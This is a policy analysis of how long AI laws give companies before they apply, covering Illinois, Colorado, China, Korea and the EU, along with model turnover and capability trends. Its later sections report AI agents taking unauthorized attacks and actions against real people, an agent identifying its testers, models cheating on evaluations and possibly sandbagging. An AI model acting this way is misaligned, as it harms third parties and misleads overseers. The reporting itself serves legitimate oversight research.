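Illinois kept its audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to use the time before 2028 to build compliance programs. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits of compliance, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

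The first duties under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begin in January 2027, when large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and protect whistleblowers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act sets no later date for the duty to report incidents within 72 hours, so that duty seems to begin then too. The framework and audit duties start on January 1, 2028.

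Lawmakers chose the 2028 date late in the process. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, would have started audits in January 2027 and said almost nothing about who could perform them. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). On May 19, another General Assembly amendment moved both the audits and the framework to 2028. It also required auditors to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety and banned financial interests between auditor and developer.

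The state's emergency agency, the nonprofit Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had all asked for changes, but Schweikert doesn't report which of them wanted the later date, or why. The most likely reason is that auditors and methods weren't ready. The same amendment raised the standard for auditors, and opponents had complained mainly about the lack of qualified auditors. The Act also gives a company that becomes a large developer after 2028 only 90 days before its audit duty begins. Lawmakers seem to have thought that hiring an auditor would be quick once enough were available.

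This doesn't explain why the framework deadline moved too, since a developer can write a framework without an auditor. Lawmakers may have wanted the two duties to start together. The public loses little from the change, because California requires large developers to publish a framework anyway.

Trade groups wanted Illinois to wait longer or drop the audits. Bos (2026) testified for NetChoice in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the bill required audits on "an unrealistic timeline" without defining a method for them. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) asked Governor Pritzker to follow Virginia, which had ordered a study of whether independent verification was feasible. The Consumer Technology Association argued there were too few qualified auditors.

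The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, disagreed, saying that specialist firms were already emerging and that large accounting firms could do the work (Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to pay for audits, supported the bill.

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and the opponents were right that none existed specifically for frontier model safety. But the audit is narrower than their objections suggest. An auditor mainly checks whether the company published what it had to and followed its own framework. If a company promises in its framework that a separate team will test whether each model could help with biological weapons, the auditor can check that the team exists and did the tests before release. That takes some technical knowledge, but it doesn't require agreement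 on how safe a model should be.

Bos also criticized a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, and a definition of child safety risk. Neither is in the Act that Pritzker signed.

This narrow scope also limits what the audit can achieve. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could follow its framework completely and still release something risky (Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

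As a fallback, NetChoice proposed starting audits only after a study found that the auditors and standards existed. Unlike the trigger the European Commission proposed for high-risk systems, this plan set no date by which the requirement would take effect regardless.

The first audit report may appear well after January 2028. Developers must hire an auditor every year from then on and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

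### China's one month and South Korea's pause on fines

China published its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on July 13, 2023, and they took effect on August 15. They required a company that offered a chatbot to the public to use lawfully obtained training data, prevent banned content (including political content), and handle complaints. If the service could influence public opinion, the company also had to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government.

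Companies had notice before the final measures came out, because the Cyberspace Administration of China had published a draft in April. Much of the regulatory system was also already in place. The agency had been registering recommendation algorithms since 2022, and its rules for synthetic images, audio and text had applied since January 2023. The final measures were also easier to meet than the draft, partly because they dropped a requirement to retrain a model within three months to stop it from repeating banned output.

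It also helped that few companies were selling these services to the Chinese public yet. Baidu had been testing its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with a limited group since March and opened it to everyone on August 31 after receiving approval. A chatbot company that wasn't ready could delay its launch, while a carmaker that misses a deadline may have to stop selling cars.

China's AI rules took effect before detailed standards were available. A technical document explaining how to test a model, using at least 2,000 questions, came out only in early 2024. Until then, compliance depended heavily on what officials would accept. Rules without detailed standards are easier to impose where the government can hold back a service's release and companies have little chance of challenging it in court.

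South Korea gave companies a year to prepare for its AI Basic Act, which has applied since January 22, 2026. The government then said it would not impose fines for at least another year. Companies have to tell users when they are dealing with AI, label generated content and manage the risks of high-impact systems in areas such as health care and hiring.

OpenAI seems to have treated the start of fines as its real deadline under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and Korea's pause on fines could encourage developers to do the same there. But Korea's maximum fine is only about $20,000, so large developers have little reason to care when fines start.

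### Colorado's law, replaced before it applied

In May 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI in decisions about jobs, health care, education, housing and other necessities. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. The law was due to apply in February 2026.

Colorado legislators failed to amend the state's AI law in their regular 2025 session, then postponed it by several months to June 30, 2026. Government Technology's *Colorado Passes Bill Amending Current AI Legislation* also covered the delay. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court. According to Enterprise DNA, a business website and the only source here for the suspension, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement on April 27, 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case.

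In May 2026 the legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, and Polis signed it on May 14, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to apply. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The comparison below draws on Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
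| AI covered | Tools that make an important decision or are a "substantial factor" in it | Tools that "materially influence" an important decision |
| Preventing harm | Reasonable care, risk-management programs and yearly impact assessments | None of these |
| Transparency | Required | Required, along with records |
| State rulemaking | Optional | Mandatory |
| Liability | Any responsible company could owe the full damages | Each company answers for its share of the fault |

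The main loss for job applicants is that employers no longer have to look for discrimination in advance. Applicants still get information about the automated decision. Employers also can't avoid the new law by using an old tool, because it applies to decisions made from January 2027 onward (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). This is one advantage it has over the EU's high-risk rules.

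Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between groups that wanted stronger consumer protection and others worried about costs. Many in the technology industry said companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* also cites industry criticism and the federal lawsuit. The replacement had broad bipartisan support by the time it passed, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law, was also one of the replacement's sponsors.

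Pressure from outside the state probably contributed. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the rewrite to the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and to the EU's agreement to delay its high-risk rules. According to Goodwin, these concerns led Colorado to set up a committee that recommended the changes. But the EU reached its agreement on May 7, a week before Polis signed the new law, so it can't have prompted the committee. The Commission's November 2025 proposal might have had some influence.

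The Consumer Technology Association later cited Colorado's retreat when it asked Illinois to wait and see how other states' laws worked.

### Do short lead times require light duties?

Laws usually gave companies more time to meet heavier duties. Illinois allowed six months for filing company details and 18 months for audits. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have started audits a year after its other main duties. When Colorado reduced what companies had to do, it allowed them seven and a half months instead of 20, although many had already been preparing for the old law.

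A company that already has a safety framework can revise and publish it in weeks, but an audit requires a second company with trained staff and a method, and no developer can create such a company alone.

Lead times are only loosely linked to how demanding the rules are. California, New York and Illinois require similar frameworks, but California gave developers three months to comply, New York about 12 and Illinois 18. China imposed heavier duties after one month. China's example suggests that a short lead time can work for demanding rules if the regulator has prepared and companies can hold back a product that isn't ready.

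SB 53 could start quickly because it covered a few large companies that already did much of what it required. It created no registry like China's and no power to block releases. Colorado's 2024 law covered employers, lenders and landlords, many of which had never assessed an AI tool for discrimination. Three months would probably have been too short for them. None of the US laws discussed here is evidence that a demanding new duty can work with three months' notice.

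A long lead time is also risky because it gives opponents more chances to change the law. California's legislature held no regular session between the signing of SB 53 and the date it took effect. Colorado's legislature met in two regular and two special sessions before its 2024 law was due to apply. It postponed the law in the August 2025 special session and replaced it in the 2026 regular session. The long lead time wasn't the only cause. Governor Polis had doubts from the beginning, and demanding laws tend to have both later start dates and more opponents.

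Illinois's audit requirement faces the same risk. The legislature will hold a full spring session in 2027, before the audits begin, and the trade groups that opposed them can ask for a postponement. Their case will be much weaker if several qualified firms are offering audits by then.

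## What changes when models are replaced within months

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems are not due to apply until December 2027. An engine maker might complete one redesign in that time, while AI developers will have replaced their best models several times.

### How long a model generation lasts

A model generation is the time between one flagship model and the next from the same developer. Since August 2024, OpenAI has released at least seven models that were its most capable at the time.

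| Model | Release | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | About 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 2 |

The average gap is just under four months. Counting the releases in between, such as GPT-5.4, would shorten it. Counting only whole version numbers would make it much longer, since about 13 months separate GPT-5 from GPT-6 Astra.

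Anthropic has released models even faster, with a new version of Claude Opus about every ten weeks. The web directory *Anthropic models* lists eight versions, from Opus 4, released in May 2025, to Opus 5.5, which was available by autumn 2026.

Six months is therefore a cautious estimate of how long a generation lasts. It's longer than most gaps between releases, some of which bring only small improvements, but less than half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

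### How much changes in one generation

Companies choose their own version numbers, so counting releases doesn't tell a regulator how much more a new model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve that can be written as:

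p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has a 67 percent chance on a one-hour task and a 33 percent chance on a four-hour task. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, because a model usually finishes much faster than a person.

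| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | About a working week |

The figures for Claude come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. By March, after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this prediction was much too conservative.

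The last figure in the table comes from press coverage of METR's November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it roughly triples in a six-month generation.

The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few very long tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it has since added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with more allowance for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve a model's horizon.

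The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Models also do worse on real work than on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly than the projections did between June and October 2026.

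Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

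These results are a good reason to doubt that a model with a one-week horizon can replace an employee for a week. They are less reassuring about dangerous abilities that depend on tasks whose success can be checked, such as breaking into a computer network.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI found that a newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a second range that no model had solved before.

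AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had failed every time.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same results, and a setup error had made the test somewhat easier. Even so, the models solved the range the first time AISI used it, although AISI had spent five months building it and expected it to last much longer.

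Irregular, a private testing firm, measured the same jump on different tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 17 percent of hard hacking challenges and GPT-6 Astra on 39 percent. Neither solved any from the hardest group. The older model did slightly worse on easy challenges than on hard ones, so the difficulty labels may not mean much, but the newer model did better at every level below the hardest.

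AISI's forecasts also became outdated quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Progress from The Last Ones to Zero Energy took eight months, half the extra time the Digital Omnibus gave vendors of high-risk systems.

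### Counting generations before the deadline

If a phase-in period lasts L months and a model generation lasts g months, developers release about L/g generations before the rule applies. The table shows L/g for three values of g, with L measured from the AI Act's entry into force for the EU rules and from signature for the state laws.

| Rule | Wait | g = 4 months | g = 6 months | g = 13 months |
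|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 3 months | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| EU duties for new general-purpose models | 12 months | 3 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Illinois's audits | 18 months | 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 |
| EU high-risk rules, original date | 24 months | 6 | 4 | 1.8 |
| EU high-risk rules, new date | 40 months | 10 | 6.7 | 3.1 |

If a new generation of models comes out every six months, six or seven generations will be released before the high-risk rules apply to hiring and credit tools. If only releases with a new whole version number count, there will be three. The postponement alone added between one and four generations.

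The last models released before a deadline matter most, because they are the most capable. If abilities double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a wait of L months. Over the 16 months of the EU's postponement, that is a factor of 4 if d is 8 months and about 22 if it is 3.6. These factors describe growth on tasks like METR's and AISI's, and nobody has shown that the risk from a hiring tool grows in the same way.

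L/g is also less useful for systems than for models. A vendor may keep a recruiting tool on the same model for two years because it works well enough, and many such tools use simpler software that changes slowly. L/g is most useful when the risk comes from the newest model itself.

### Fast turnover after the deadline

Once a rule for new products applies, rapid replacement starts to help, because it brings the products in use under the rule sooner. If products last T years and owners replace an equal number every year, the rule covers a share t/T of the products in use t years after the deadline, and all of them after T years.

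| Years after the deadline | Truck that lasts 20 years | Model that lasts 2 years | Model that lasts 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 25% | 100% | 100% |

A model that its developer runs on its own computers can realistically be expected to stay available for one to two years. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4 for about 13 months and Opus 3 for about 22, and the older models whose withdrawal dates appeared earlier were available for similar periods. Anthropic retires models because keeping them available is costly and complicated, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

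The two effects can be added together. During the phase-in period every product in use is free of the new rule, which makes L years of uncovered use. After the deadline the uncovered share falls steadily from 1 to 0 over T years, which adds another T/2. The total is:

uncovered use = L + T/2

| | L | T | Before the deadline | After the deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck standard | 6 years | 20 years | 6.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
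| High-risk AI rule | 3.3 years | 1 year | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 |

For trucks, most of the uncovered use comes after the deadline, which fits the finding that old trucks kept emissions high for years after 2007. Shortening the phase-in by a year would therefore remove only 6 percent of trucks' uncovered use, compared with 26 percent for AI models that last a year. Ending grandfathering at the deadline would remove 63 percent for trucks but only 13 percent for the AI models.

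A truck regulator therefore gains most by dealing with old trucks, and an AI regulator by starting sooner. The calculation assumes that the number of products in use stays constant. But AI use is growing, so the last year of the wait matters more than the first.

### Models and systems that stay in use

The t/T formula fails for models that people can download, such as Meta's Llama, because nobody can withdraw the copies. Most users will still move to better models, so many of those who stay with an old one may do so because it has no safeguards or because they have removed them.

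Downloadable models are also only months behind the best closed models. In July 2026 AISI reported that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. If the gap stays at 7 months or less, anyone will be able to download the equivalent of the closed models released in the first 33 months of a 40-month wait by the time the wait ends. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the latest jumps in capability.

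Systems can also outlive the models inside them. When Anthropic retires a model, software that depends on it stops working until someone chooses a replacement. Make, a platform that companies use to automate office tasks, warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any request to Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would return an error after that date. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model.

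Frequent model replacement affects hiring tools that are exempt from the EU's rules until their vendors significantly change the design. If such a tool depends on a model that Anthropic or OpenAI runs, the vendor will probably have to switch models within a year or two. If regulators treated that switch as a significant change, most exemptions of this kind would end quickly. Otherwise, the exemption could continue through repeated model changes.

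A vendor could keep its exemption by building on a downloadable model, which nobody can take away. The rule would then reward vendors for keeping old models in use, although newer ones may be fairer or more accurate.

### Rules that age before they apply

A rule can be out of date on the day it starts to apply if lawmakers wrote it for older technology. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by purpose, such as ranking job applicants or controlling an elevator, and set no duties for developers of models without a specific purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. The lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models before adopting it in 2024.

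They could do this only because the law was unfinished. If the EU had adopted the draft at the end of 2021 and then waited 40 months, the rules would have taken effect in the spring of 2025 with no duties for the companies behind the most widely used AI models.

Lawmakers can still amend a law during its phase-in period. The Omnibus added "nudification" apps to the Act's list of banned uses. But this took a new legislative process, and the same amendment postponed the high-risk rules.

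AI agents could cause the next mismatch. An agent pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as email or a web browser. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that act with some autonomy, so it covers agents. But the duties for high-risk systems are better suited to a tool that gives a person an answer than to one that acts on its own.

Suppose an employer asks a general office agent to fill a vacancy. The agent reads 300 applications, writes to ten people and arranges interviews. If a tool only ranks applicants, a recruiter can overrule the ranking before anyone acts on it. Here the agent has already acted, and the recruiter may never look at the other 290 applications. It's also unclear who should have tested the agent for bias, because its vendor didn't sell it as a hiring tool. Under the Act, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose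 can take on the provider's duties, so the employer might have to assess the agent without access to its inner workings.

Sorting systems by purpose also misses harm unrelated to that purpose. AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks on the software supply chain, the shared code that other programs rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI also disclosed an incident in which agents it was testing took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Programming isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, however much damage a programming agent might do. The Act's separate duties for the most advanced models address some of this risk.

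A common reply, which is largely right, is that well-written duties don't become outdated, because they concern a company's process and not its technology. A company can look for risks, test its product, keep records and report incidents whether it sells a ranking tool or an agent. The AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk was outdated within a few years, but its duty to manage risks could apply to products that nobody had imagined in 2021. Companies can also start following a process without redesigning anything, which weakens the case for a long phase-in period.

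But a process depends on the quality of its tests. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and in May 2026 it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If every model passes or every model fails a test, a company can carry out the required testing and learn very little.

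### How firms may behave while they wait

Early compliance is less attractive when products are short-lived. A bank that kept an extra €1 billion of profit in 2011 could still count it toward the full capital requirement in 2019, but an AI developer that tested a model in 2024 can't use the results for a different model in 2027. A developer that cares only about the law has no reason to test a model it will retire before the deadline. Staff, methods and record-keeping carry over from one model to the next, so companies are more likely to put these in place early than to assess each model early.

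Stockpiling old models makes little sense for most customers. A trucking company that bought a truck a year early mainly lost the interest on its money, but if time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that commits to an AI model a year early gets one with about a tenth of the time horizon it could have had by waiting. Customers also can't store a model that the developer runs. Pre-buying therefore remains a concern mainly for downloadable models and for high-risk systems that vendors can exempt with one early sale.

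Lobbying for postponement is just as much a problem with AI rules, as the Omnibus and Colorado's law have already shown. Fast progress also lets companies argue that a rule was written for technology nobody uses anymore. Even when the argument is sincere, accepting it can lead to repeated delays, because each postponement makes the rule older and so strengthens the case for the next one.

### Tests that a model can recognize

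Gaming tests may be a bigger problem for AI than it was for cars. European carmakers had eight years to tune their cars for a test that didn't change. An AI developer with a 40-month wait can train six or seven generations of models for a published test. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could lengthen its model's measured time horizon by training it on hacking contests, because METR used few tasks of two to four hours and took most of them from such contests. The post offers no proof that any developer did this.

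A model can also learn to recognize when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the laboratory test, but an AI model may learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it, because training rewards good test results. A ban on defeat devices would be hard to apply to a developer that didn't know its model behaved differently under test.

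AISI showed in April 2026 that an agent can discover who is testing it. It ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment and took steps to keep the agent from learning where it was. OpenClaw still identified AISI by name, identified one of the human operators and reconstructed part of AISI's research history. AISI's summary doesn't report that OpenClaw behaved any better afterward.

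Models also cheat on tests in simpler ways, such as finding a shortcut to a high score. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Such cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, which would mislead a regulator that required a minimum accuracy. For a rule that applies only to dangerous models, the greater risk is a model that deliberately does badly to seem harmless.

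METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to check GPT-5's written reasoning for both problems. METR found many cases of cheating but concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI has since released several generations of models, and METR expected the method to need considerable work as models improved.

The EU reduced gaming of emissions tests by testing cars on the road. The closest equivalent for AI is examining records of how a system behaved with real users. This is harder to game because real use is more varied than any test. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep such logs, but for hiring tools this requirement also starts only in December 2027.

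## Other ways to time a rule: triggers, conditional delays and rewards for acting early

Instead of starting a duty on a fixed date, lawmakers can make companies prove that they need more time, start the duty when a model becomes dangerous, or wait until compliance is cheap. They can also keep a fixed date and make the wait less harmful, for example by imposing lighter duties in the meantime.

### Extra time for companies that can prove they need it

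On December 31, 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require a 90 percent cut in two pollutants from new cars, carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons), by model year 1975. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Nobody yet had technology that could do this, so Congress added what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". A manufacturer could ask the EPA for one extra year, which the agency could grant only if it found that:

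- the delay was essential to the public interest or public health
- the manufacturer had made every good-faith effort to comply
- the manufacturer had shown that effective technology wouldn't be available in time
- a study by the National Academy of Sciences, and other information, didn't suggest otherwise.

Five manufacturers applied in the spring of 1972, and the EPA refused them all in May. Four of them went to a federal appeals court, and the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) shows how little evidence either side had. Manufacturers and their suppliers had run 500 test cars. Only one car met the limits, and none had covered the 50,000 miles for which a car had to stay clean. The EPA had therefore made a prediction:

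emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

To account for aging, the EPA multiplied the hydrocarbon emissions of Ford's cars at 4,000 miles by 0.8, which implies that a car gets cleaner as it ages. The National Academy of Sciences multiplied them by 2.5. The limit was 0.41 grams per mile, so a car could emit 0.51 grams per mile at 4,000 miles and pass by the EPA's method, but only 0.16 by the Academy's. General Motors had hardly tested the best kind of catalytic converter, a device that cleans exhaust with a chemical reaction. So the EPA started with the emissions of General Motors cars without converters and estimated how much a converter tested mainly on Fords would have removed.

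In February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA. The manufacturers had produced real test results, so the agency had to show that its prediction was reliable. The judges also compared the costs of the two possible mistakes. Their reasoning amounts to this rule:

refuse the delay if p < H / (H + E)

Here p is the chance that the technology won't be ready, H is the harm from an unnecessary delay, and E is the harm from refusing a delay that manufacturers needed. If E is four times H, the agency should refuse only when it is more than 80 percent sure that the technology will be ready. The court gave no numbers, but it thought E was larger than H. Cars built to the 1974 limits already emitted 80 percent less hydrocarbons than uncontrolled cars, so one more year at those limits would add little pollution. Drivers might also keep their old cars longer if the new ones ran badly.

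An EPA official, George Allen, had argued the opposite, that the agency could relax the limits later if it wrongly refused a delay, but couldn't take back a delay that companies had relied on. The court answered that a late relaxation would hurt the company that had prepared best. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, but cleaner cars cost more and drove worse. If the EPA relaxed the limits at the last minute, Ford would be left with less attractive cars. The judges also didn't believe the government would close the factories of a company that missed the deadline, because about one US job in seven depended on cars. They thought a limited exception would make the final deadline easier to enforce.

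Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could assess the engineering. He would have made the EPA open its methods to challenge before it decided. Courts would have the same difficulty assessing the technical issues in a dispute over how to test an AI model.

### What the catalytic converter shows

The EPA granted the extra year in April 1973. By March 1975 the deadline had moved to model year 1977, and carmakers wanted another year from the EPA, according to a *Science* article reprinted in the Congressional Record. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) recount in *Innovation and Technology Policy* that in 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the other two to 1981. The limits arrived five or six years late, and Congress also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams.

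The technology arrived sooner, with almost all carmakers introducing catalytic converters in 1975 and a more advanced type between 1979 and 1981, according to a report published by the California Air Resources Board. A report for the U.S. Department of Transportation traces the advanced converter to research by carmakers and chemical firms in the 1950s. But carmakers had shown little interest in paying for such devices until the law forced them to.

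Tao, Garnsey and colleagues (2009) explain in *Innovation as Response to Emissions Legislation* why carmakers might have preferred that none of them could meet the emissions limits. The government would then probably have had to exempt them all. Johnson Matthey, a British precious-metals company, had the opposite interest because it hoped to sell catalysts to carmakers. It showed that its catalyst worked, which made it harder for carmakers to call the limits impossible.

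The requests for extra time also made information public. A 1969 court settlement had barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this left an information vacuum, which the EPA's hearings and technical assessments helped to fill.

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare the catalytic converter with the airbag. The US Department of Transportation ordered airbags in 1969, but they didn't become compulsory for nearly 20 years. Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to politics and the regulatory process rather than to cost or complexity. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the argument, carmakers had more reason to believe the EPA because it needed an act of Congress to postpone its rule, while the car-safety agency could postpone its own. Tao and colleagues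 report that Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, also emphasized competition between carmakers and uncertainty about the technology.

This account is plausible, but it rests on two cases. Lee and colleagues object that it treats technology as a "black-box" and ignores how much carmakers depended on suppliers. The account also overstates how firm the EPA's deadline was, since the agency could suspend the limits for a year without Congress, and carmakers asked it to do so again in 1975. Chrysler may also have doubted the threat. The blog post *Regulator credibility* quotes a 2008 book on Gerard and Lave's suggestion that the company may have failed to invest in research because it expected weak enforcement.

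A conditional delay moves some of the lobbying into a public hearing, where companies have to produce test data. It also limits how much extra time they can win at each hearing, although they can still apply again or go to the legislature. Its main drawback is that it discourages early compliance, because a company that complies early ruins its own case for more time. Applicants can also manipulate the results, since they run the tests that are supposed to show they can't comply. Pre-buying becomes riskier for buyers who don't know whether the deadline will be postponed.

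The procedure would have to be much faster for AI. The EPA took 13 months, or about two model generations, to get from the first application to its final decision, including the court case.

### Duties that start when a model becomes dangerous

A capability trigger starts a duty when a model reaches a measured level of ability. Anthropic published the first company framework with such triggers in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI.

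An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, known as ASL-3, if tests showed that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The policy let the company release a model if the model was far enough below the danger threshold, or if the company had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need stronger ones.

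This design is appealing because the duty takes effect when the risk appears, whether that takes six months or six years. It can also lead companies to comply early. Anthropic (2026) writes that when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and built filters to block dangerous questions and answers. It had left the requirements for much more capable models largely undefined, hoping to write them once it knew more.

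Triggers are hard to apply when the risk is hard to measure. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high either, because answering questions is easier than making a pathogen. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

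Anthropic's commitments have changed. The company revised its policy in March and May 2025, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The February 2026 version made a larger change by separating what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress on them. It describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

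Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the tests were ambiguous, governments were acting slowly, and no single company could build some of the safeguards. On the last point, it cited a RAND report that found it was not currently possible to protect a model from the most capable state hackers. By July, the policy had reached version 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

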